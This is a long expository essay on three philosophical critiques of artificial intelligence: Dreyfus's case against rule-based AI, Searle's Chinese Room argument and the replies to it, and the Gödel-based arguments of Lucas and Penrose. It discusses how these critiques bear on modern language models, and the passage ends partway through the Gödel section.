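# Philosophical skepticism about AI, 1960s to 1990s: Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose

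## Dreyfus against rule-based intelligence, 1965 to 1992

Philosophical skepticism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that machines of some kind, usually digital computers, cannot think, understand or act as people do, and that better engineering would not change this. Three critics developed its best-known versions. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onward that nobody can put human skill into explicit rules. John Searle, another American philosopher, argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 and again in 1994 that mathematical insight is not computable. Dreyfus wrote first, and he wrote about particular programs, so understanding his case requires some knowledge of what those programs did.

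AI got its name at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. For about three decades, most of the field worked on what Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, calls symbolic AI: programmers write explicit symbols and rules, and a computer follows them. A symbol is like the word "dog", which does not look like a dog. The computer handles it by its shape alone, using rules that turn one string of symbols into another. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research organization, turned this approach into a hypothesis about minds. They held that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", as Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recount in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. On this view, anything intelligent, including a brain, would turn out to be such a system, and a large enough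 system could be organized to be intelligent.

Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw could cite their own programs as evidence. The Logic Theorist searched for proofs in elementary logic by trial and error, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to skip unpromising options. It proved 38 of 52 theorems chosen from Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed two years later. It compared descriptions of the current situation and the goal, applied an operation that reduced the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. This method could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

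In 1957 Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

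### Early success, then stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when, by Brey's account, students told him that computers had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. RAND hired him through Stuart Dreyfus, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research, and published his evaluation over their objections. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported the same pattern in four fields, with quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns.

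Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs did badly. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that after nine years of work, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems, which looked less impressive after the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and gained little beyond a mechanical dictionary and a better appreciation of how ambiguous sentences are. Pattern recognition programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn hand-printed letters, but no machine could read an ordinary printed page.

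Dreyfus also traced a geometry program's proof about isosceles triangles to Pappus, who wrote around the year 300. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had hailed the proof as new, saying that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years.

A slowdown is weak evidence by itself, since researchers in any field solve the easy problems first. The paper's argument depends mainly on Dreyfus's explanation of the slowdown, which was that people do these tasks in ways that step-by-step search leaves out.

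### What the chess player notices

Dreyfus's main example is a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then works through what would follow from pushing a pawn. Dreyfus called this working-through "counting out" and agreed that computers can do it. But the player probably did not find the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions in a move. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of attention and make one area look interesting, so that the player "zeroes in" on it before any counting starts. He called this fringe consciousness, borrowing from the psychologist William James.

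Dreyfus rejected the possible reply that the player counts unconsciously and very fast. He argued that if this unconscious counting works well, the player has no reason to stop it at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, and if it works poorly, doing the same thing consciously brings no advantage.

People can also tell the essential from the accidental. One of Newell and Simon's subjects, working on a logic exercise, saw that a rule should have applied to only one side of an expression and went back to correct the step. GPS had no equivalent ability. When the researchers later wrote a program that could plan, they first sorted its twelve operators themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus considered this sorting to be the insight, which people had supplied before the program ran.

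Understanding language requires ambiguity tolerance. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are, and Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work it out. Dreyfus added the example "stand near me", which can mean pressing close or standing a mile off, depending on whether the speaker is addressing a child in a crowd or a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People make the meaning only as precise as their purpose requires. Recognizing a face or a painter's style requires all three abilities at once.

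### Three obstacles in principle

Dreyfus admitted that none of this proves a computer could not reach the same results by other means. He also granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he thought it hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He then tried to establish a limit by examining the information a program would have to process, rather than the processing itself.

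Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance, and a machine using these facts might beat the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and once in a while a fact like that decides the race. A program that tries to examine every possibly relevant fact will never finish, because there is no end to them, but if it works from a fixed list, it will sometimes lose to an intelligent person. Sampling the excluded facts at random would not help, because the program would need a list of them to sample from.

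Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped run AI research at MIT, challenged this example in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), pointing out that human bettors miss the goldenrod too. A finite machine will sometimes do worse than some person, but so will any other person. The argument therefore rules out only a superhuman intelligence that overlooks nothing. This correctly answers a claimed proof of impossibility, but it does not explain how people think of an unusual but relevant fact without searching through a list, which was the question symbolic AI repeatedly faced.

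Dreyfus argued that planning leads to a regress. Before a search can start on an ill-defined problem, someone has to decide which facts and operations matter. If a planning program does this, it needs a way to tell the essential from the inessential, which requires another planning program, and so on until a programmer steps in. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because a vague dissatisfaction guides them, and their goal often becomes definite only when they find what relieves that dissatisfaction.

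A word's meaning depends on its context, which in turn depends partly on what the word means, so a program that must make every meaning exact has to settle all the words before it can settle any. Similarly, whether a chess piece is in danger depends on features of the whole position, and some of those features depend on which pieces are in danger. This is the weakest of the three obstacles, because a digital computer can hold graded guesses about all the words and revise them together, which is roughly what language models now do.

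Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and gave a verdict on each.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Programs in 1965 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant; people learn by repetition | The word game "Geography", mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation, reflex responses to rigid patterns | Decision trees, list search | Programmable |
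| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but stay implicit; people learn from clear examples | Riddles, ill-defined problems, translating a natural language, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | None | Intractable for digital computers |
| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people mostly learn by rule | Nim, checkers, theorems in mathematics that a mechanical procedure can settle, reading a typed page | Algorithms, or search to a limited depth | Programmable; the field's only unqualified successes |
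| IV. Complex formal | Formal in principle, too large to calculate in practice; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, theorems in mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle, complex patterns in noise | Search with heuristics | Programmable only to a small extent |

For the near future, Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player who had zeroed in on part of the board could have a machine count out the alternatives, and a translator could use a mechanical dictionary. He argued that real progress on everyday intelligence would require machines that were not digital, and that the brain was the only existing model for them.

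### Papert's memo and the Mac Hack game

In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965), Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter *SIGART* printed the game with his remark as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

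Dreyfus was right about the sentence. But he had also written that the boundary of possible progress was near, and Papert's criticism of that claim left him with a dilemma. If Mac Hack's respectable tournament play counted as a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If not, a "near" boundary could still be beyond what most people can do.

Papert's memo is abusive in places, but several of its technical points are sound. Dreyfus had attributed the success of checkers programs to their ability to explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert calculated that even with only five choices at each turn, this would mean examining 5²⁰ lines of play, about 95 trillion, which would take a computer about three years at one per microsecond. Dreyfus also wrote as though a computer had to read through a list item by item, when programmers already had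 faster ways of finding things. Papert's most serious objection, and the one that has held up best, is that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

### The four assumptions and the body

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, extended his attack from the programs to the ideas behind them, which he traced from Plato through Hobbes and Leibniz to Alan Turing. He attributed researchers' continued confidence, despite apparently stalled progress, to four assumptions.

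The *biological assumption* is that the brain runs a symbol-processing program, as a computer's hardware does. Dreyfus saw no good evidence for it. As early as 1965, he cited physiological work showing that the junctions between nerve cells add up graded signals, unlike on-off switches. This weakens the comparison between neurons and digital circuits, although a symbol system could perhaps run on analog parts.

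The *psychological assumption* is that the mind thinks by applying formal rules to symbols, however the brain works. Newell and Simon defended it by matching the steps of the General Problem Solver (GPS) against what their subjects said aloud. One such match had five exceptions. Dreyfus complained that they filled the gaps with unconscious steps, for which the only evidence was the assumption they were trying to prove.

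An engineer who accepts neither of these can still hold the *epistemological assumption* that formal rules can reproduce what people know, even if people do not use such rules. Brey uses the word "hot" to illustrate the problem with this assumption. Under one rule, "hot" means high in temperature, and under another, it means sharp-tasting and burning to the mouth. A further rule might select the second meaning when the text is about Mexican food, but a Mexican dish can also be hot from the oven. The rule for applying the other rules therefore needs exceptions, which need rules of their own, and so on without end.

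The *ontological assumption* is that the world people know consists of facts that are independent of one another. Dreyfus, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, denied this. A carpenter encounters a hammer as a thing for driving nails when working, and as a weapon when facing an intruder. People think of the hammer as a neutral object with a list of properties only later, when they step back and abstract.

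Dreyfus opposed all four with the claim that intelligence needs a situation and a body. Brey's example of a situation is a shopper who has locked the car keys in the car. The goal is unclear at first (getting the keys, getting home, keeping an appointment), and a wire hanger lying in the street becomes relevant only as the shopper looks for a solution. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus complained that philosophers since Plato had treated the body as an obstacle to reason when it was indispensable. He drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of perception. People can find their way around a room without first analyzing it, and Dreyfus thought this bodily skill lets them pick out what matters.

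Brey finds the claim about the body unclear. If it means that thinking takes place throughout the body, it fails for abstract thought, since people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can still reason. It is more plausible as a claim about development, since children first use numbers on objects they can handle, and abstract reasoning may grow out of such handling. Neither reading makes artificial minds impossible. Dreyfus wrote that he saw no reason in principle against an artificial agent with a body, provided its components were sufficiently like human ones.

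### Neural networks in 1988 and 1992

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from many numerical connections that training adjusts, with no hand-written rules for the task. Frank Rosenblatt built early ones, called perceptrons, in the 1950s. In 1969, Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published a book that proved the limits of the simplest kind and suggested that more complex kinds would be no better. Neural network research then lost most of its funding. Papert saw that more computing power might change everything, but he had helped to shut down the research that would eventually benefit most from it.

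When neural networks came back in the 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed them, because a network can learn a skill without anyone having a theory of it. But they were not optimistic, and wrote that networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

The Dreyfus brothers worried about how neural networks generalize. A trained network has to treat new cases as the same type as the old ones, but any set of examples fits more than one type, just as any "continue this sequence" puzzle has more than one possible answer. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable. A designer can limit what a network may infer, but the network then relies on the designer's good sense, which will not carry over to other contexts. The brothers suggested that to generalize as people do, a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, along with human needs, desires and emotions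 and a humanlike body.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) regarded the dispute over symbolic AI as history. He conceded that no one had proved such AI impossible, but he thought it had reached a dead end and that he could now better explain why. Stuart Dreyfus had observed that a beginner at chess follows rules, such as those about material or control of the center, while a competent player sees the position in terms of goals and a grandmaster sees at once what to do. On this account, insisting that the expert still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously is like insisting that cyclists ride with invisible training wheels. Defenders of symbolic AI had always asked what could produce expert behavior if not rules, and neural networks provided an answer.

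Dreyfus's position changed more than he acknowledged. In 1965 he had said that no digital computer could have the flexibility of everyday intelligence, but the networks he praised in 1992 ran as simulations on digital computers.

### The 1965 verdicts in 2026

Dreyfus had in effect made two predictions. His prediction that hand-written rules would not capture everyday understanding has held up well, much better than the other. Its most direct test was CYC, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in over a million assertions, such as that unsupported objects fall. Brey reported that by 2001 no one still expected CYC to solve machine translation. The systems that now translate and converse are large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text without being given a rule for telling playpens from writing pens.

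Chess is the exception. IBM's Deep Blue, which Brey counts as symbolic AI, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Brey answers that chess, unlike medicine or economics, has a finite space of moves to search. That is a fair reason not to generalize from Deep Blue, but Dreyfus knew in 1965 that chess was finite and still thought heuristic programs had little future in it.

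Dreyfus's prediction that digital computers would fail was wrong. Language models, whether or not they understand what they write, handle riddles, loosely stated requests and translation, all of which fall in the area he called totally intractable. In his complex formal area, programs play chess and Go better than any human.

Dreyfus also placed the recognition of varied and distorted patterns in the intractable area, but machines have since made progress there too. In 2001 Brey reported neural networks that recognized human faces from different angles, though no program could yet interpret the meaning of images. Models that take in both pictures and text now describe photographs and answer questions about them.

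A defender of Dreyfus can still point to how some successful programs work. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a trained network to pick out promising moves and a search to work out their consequences. This is close to zeroing in followed by counting out, with digital hardware performing both steps.

The defense can also extend to the claim about bodies. Language models learn from text in which people with bodies, needs and purposes wrote down what mattered to them, and the models may have picked up a human sense of relevance from it. If so, the Dreyfus brothers were right that this sense comes from having a body, needs and purposes, but wrong to suggest in 1988 that a network must have a humanlike body of its own to acquire it.

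## Searle's Chinese Room, 1980 to the present

Dreyfus had argued that rule-based programs would fail at everyday tasks. John Searle, his colleague at the University of California, Berkeley, assumed for the sake of argument that they would succeed. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagined a program whose answers nobody could tell apart from a person's, and argued that a computer running it would still understand nothing.

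Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People who hear this know, without being told, that the man did not eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

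Searle distinguished two views of such programs. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Searle did not object to this view. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind. If strong AI is true of Schank's programs, the machine understands the story, and the program also explains how people understand it. Searle did not attribute either claim to Schank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by 2015 Schank held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

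### Inside the room

To test a theory of the mind, Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked according to the theory. He imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look like meaningless squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what characters to hand back. The rules identify every character by its shape alone.

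The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he understands and answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't know that the Chinese stories are about restaurants.

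Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing he lacks in the room. He was more cautious about whether people understand English by running a program. He admitted that he had not disproved this, and had shown only that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
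2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Most of the later debate concerns the difference between the first step, which is about any system that runs the program, and the second, which is about the man in the room.

Ten years later, Searle gave a more general version of the argument in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). It uses the distinction between syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what the symbols mean).

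1. Computer programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantics.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs alone do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

The second premise reflects what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. For example, a thought is about the last election because the thinker attaches meanings to the words. Searle uses the Chinese Room to support the third premise.

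Neither version limits what a machine can do, so a computer that outdid every human being in conversation would not refute Searle. He regarded people as biological machines that think, and he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He argued that such a machine would need causal powers equal to those that produce thought in the brain, and that running a program could not supply them.

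Searle compared strong AI to expecting a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. The comparison works only if understanding is like rain, in that simulating it doesn't produce the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and for most purposes that is calculating. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or calculation, so the example cannot settle it.

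### The systems reply

One common reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese characters, and that the whole system understands. Nobody expects a computer's central processor to understand a story by itself.

Searle responded by changing the thought experiment so that the man memorizes the rules and the characters, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either, because the system is a part of him.

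That last step does not follow, because a part of someone can do things that the person cannot. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the player's brain may solve tensor equations to guide the catch, though the player could not solve one on paper. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole deny that the man would become the system by memorizing it. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker unaware of the Chinese speaker in the same head.

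Searle had considered this possibility and found the two subsystems not "even remotely alike". He wrote that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and Searle's critics were asking whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than the man does.

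Searle's better objection was that the only reason to credit the subsystem with understanding is that it has the right inputs and outputs and a program connecting them, and the two sides disagree about whether these are enough. He added that a stomach also takes something in and transforms it, so by the same standard it would understand too. The stomach is a poor comparison, since nobody can put new questions to it and get sensible answers. But he was right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands. It shows only that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the room does.

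### The virtual mind reply

In 1980 Marvin Minsky and others suggested a variant in which running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole room, and it is this mind that understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a game console that runs two characters, one clever and fluent in Chinese, the other stupid and able to speak only English. The console cannot be identical with both, because their traits conflict.

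Cole developed the reply by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A program that passes for a native speaker must also answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his memories, beliefs and tastes would play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, whose beliefs and desires come from the program and its database. Cole also imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, as two speakers with different memories, each of whom denies knowing the other's language.

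Cole's conclusion is conditional, and it does not show that anyone understands Chinese. A character in a novel also has traits that differ from the author's, but the character does not exist. The cases differ in that a novelist who understands the language writes every line the character speaks. Nobody in the room does that, and the programmers need not have foreseen the questions. Cole does establish that the operator's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that no one else does, because Searle would fail to understand it whether or not the program had created a mind that understood it.

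The dispute is about whether "nothing in the room understands" follows from "the operator does not understand". Searle's supporters find it too strange to believe that anything other than the operator could understand. Penrose, for example, thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the operator's work without affecting his own consciousness. This strangeness may be a reason for doubt, but it is not the "simple and decisive refutation" that Searle had claimed.

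### Robots, simulated brains and other minds

Other critics agreed that the computer in the room does not understand and proposed changing it. A reply from Yale puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on connections to the world as well as on a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he does not know this and sees only more symbols.

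The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between the robot and the world, and that other kinds might still work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many philosophers think that thoughts get their meaning from causal links to the things they are about. On such theories, the robot could have the links it needs for meaning, whatever the man inside knows. Searle's answer again relies on the man's ignorance. His first point holds, however, because anyone whose argument depends on the robot has conceded that the program alone is not enough for understanding.

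Researchers at Berkeley and MIT replied by proposing a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In response, Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man opens and closes valves as the program directs, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle held that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. The man only works the valves, so this conclusion no longer depends on what he knows, and the reader has to share Searle's intuition that water pipes cannot understand.

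Block had described a similar case in 1978, in which every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers and calls them when their own phone rings. The lists reproduce the pattern of signals between the neurons of someone in pain. Block asked whether it was plausible that the nation could be in pain while no citizen felt any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole challenged the intuition that this was implausible by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English.

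The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing the cells of a brain one by one, each doing exactly what the old cell did. If Searle is right, the person would probably go on speaking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say at which chip this would happen, or why. The case makes Searle's view look much stranger than the Chinese Room does, but it does not refute him, because he could accept that meaning is lost gradually.

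Another reply from Yale was that people know other minds only by behavior, so they should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that the question is what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, not how they know it is there. He agreed that a robot that behaved like a person would convince almost anyone that it understood, until they learned that a program accounted for everything it did. Searle's reply is a fair answer to someone who defines understanding as behavior. It is less helpful on whether behavior is evidence of understanding, because it assumes the Chinese room has shown that the behavior can occur without understanding.

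### The luminous room

*Scientific American* printed Searle's 1990 argument beside *Could a Machine Think?*, a response by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990). The Churchlands agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but they denied that Searle could know his third premise to be true. They thought it assumed most of what he wanted to prove, and they built a parallel argument to show this flaw.

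The Churchlands imagined a critic responding to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. He concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. As proof, he has a man wave a magnet in a dark room, which stays pitch-black. But Maxwell was right, and the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. The man waves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. The Churchlands concluded that being unable to imagine how symbols could produce meaning is no evidence that they cannot.

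Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while formal symbols have none beyond triggering the next step of the program. The man in the room could decide to read the same symbols as chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, so nothing in the symbols makes them Chinese. He added that if the Churchlands meant the physics of the hardware, their argument could not help strong AI, because its supporters hold that any hardware will do.

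This leaves out the difference between a program and a computer running it. The program does nothing by itself, but the computer is a physical device whose states cause one another in a definite pattern, and devices made of many materials can share that pattern. In a parody reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers argued that recipes are syntactic and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle later argued that even a wall could count as running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. Block and Chalmers replied that a computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right steps with different input.

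The luminous room shows that Searle's third premise needs more support than the Chinese room gives it. Searle said he had spent little time arguing for the premise because he took it to be a logical truth. But none of this shows that a pattern of causes can produce meaning. Maxwell had equations that predicted how light behaves, and nobody has a comparable theory of meaning.

The Churchlands placed their hopes in neural networks, which they thought escaped the argument because networks do not work by applying rules to symbols. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym" full of men who do the work of a network's nodes and connections, none of whom speaks Chinese. The Churchlands pointed out that no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a fair copy of the brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 earths. Searle was right, though, that an ordinary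 computer can carry out any computation a parallel network can, one step at a time, and that the man in the room could too. If the original argument succeeds, it therefore covers neural networks as well.

### Language models in the room

In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because the program it assumed was so far beyond existing technology "as to amount to science fiction". That objection no longer holds, because large language models converse fluently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger".

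Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, a newsletter essay, argues that language models have the semantics Searle said computers lack. In training, a model gives each word a long list of numbers that work like map coordinates. On a toy map with one axis for deadliness and another for speed, a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings sit close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Such a map relates words only to other words, but models that also process images can recognize an apple through a phone camera and suggest desserts to make with it.

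The essay also cites researchers who study the inner workings of models and say they are learning to find and alter representations of concepts. Such findings bear directly on Searle's claim that any meaning in a computer exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. If altering a representation changes what the model writes, the representation helps determine the output, whether or not anyone interprets it.

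A defender of Searle can accept all of this. A language model runs on arithmetic, which the man in the room could do with pencil and paper, given enough time. He would have the coordinates of "hamburger" in front of him and still not know what the word means. Pictures would reach him as more numbers, as they did inside the robot. Nonzero therefore goes too far in declaring the argument dead. The map gives the room something that Schank's scripts lacked, but only someone who already accepts the systems reply or the virtual mind reply will count it as understanding.

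Language models make Searle's position harder to defend in one respect. He had said that an observer can assign unlimited meanings to a program's symbols. But a map that places thousands of words according to how people use them, and links them to pictures, would be very hard to interpret as a record of chess moves. Such a map also has much of what causal theories of meaning require. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that most machines lack beliefs because their states don't have the right history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, his account seems to leave room for artificial systems that acquire that history by learning, and language models acquire their representations in training.

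Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as about "consciousness or intentionality", although the 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing. Nonzero sets conscious experience aside and counts a system as understanding if it processes information broadly as a brain does when a person understands. Language models may well meet that standard in part. Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle since the 1980s, thinks that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding, and there is no agreed way to test for that feeling.

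The models' own statements do not help settle whether they understand language, because training shapes those statements. In 2024 ChatGPT first claimed to understand English and then, when asked about Searle, denied that it had genuine comprehension.

Better performance cannot settle the dispute, because Searle granted perfect performance from the start. Each improvement brings real programs closer to the one he imagined in 1980, and a halt in progress would not have supported him. The dispute is about whether the right processing is enough for understanding. Both sides need an argument for their answer, and Searle's needed to rest on more than the operator's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese.

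If Searle is right that a system can do everything an understanding person does without understanding anything, no test of behavior can detect the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection could not have selected for understanding either, which makes it puzzling that people evolved to understand. Searle could answer that the same brain processes produce both understanding and behavior in people, so selection for useful behavior also produced understanding.

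## Gödel's theorem against the machine mind, from Lucas to Penrose

Searle granted that a computer might answer questions as well as any person, but denied that it would understand them. J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, and later Roger Penrose argued that a computer could not even match people's performance, at least in mathematics. Both relied on two theorems about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

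### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In Peano arithmetic, the standard example, the axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers and allow proofs by induction. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can list a system's theorems. The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, notes that, conversely, any machine that produces theorems corresponds to some formal system. Any limit on what formal systems can prove therefore also limits which theorems a computer can produce.

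Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then build a sentence G(F), now called its Gödel sentence. It means that no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F, or more simply, "F does not prove this sentence".

Suppose F proves G(F). Then some number is the code of that proof. Checking a proof is a routine calculation that F can carry out, so F also proves that this number is the code of a proof of G(F). But in proving G(F), F has proved that no such number exists, so F is inconsistent. If F is consistent, therefore, it cannot prove G(F), and since that is what G(F) means, G(F) is true. This is the main part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

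The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument and Gödel's caution

Lucas argued in 1961 that if the mind is a machine, its mathematical output must match that of some formal system F. F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G(F), but people who follow Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true. The mind can therefore do something that F cannot, so it is not F. Lucas applied the same argument to any other proposed system and concluded that the mind is not a machine.

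Gödel's reasoning yields only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)", which F can also prove. To go further than F, people would have to know that F is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers (1995) points out that a system capturing all human mathematical reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and that nobody has given a reason to think people could tell whether it was consistent. If people are such a system, then by Gödel's second theorem they could not prove their own consistency.

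The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) shows in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* how hard it can be to recognize consistency. His example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. No computer can tell of every formal system whether it is consistent, so Lucas could not assume that a person can without assuming his conclusion.

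A programmer could add G(F) to F as an axiom, but the larger system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every system extended this way. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no procedure fixed in advance can continue these additions through all the infinite series of stages that mathematicians can define. This limit would favor the mind only if people could always continue, and Chalmers suggests that the rules eventually become too complex for people to recognize as valid.

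Gödel had drawn a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can solve. He believed the mind does surpass machines, but did not claim to have proved it.

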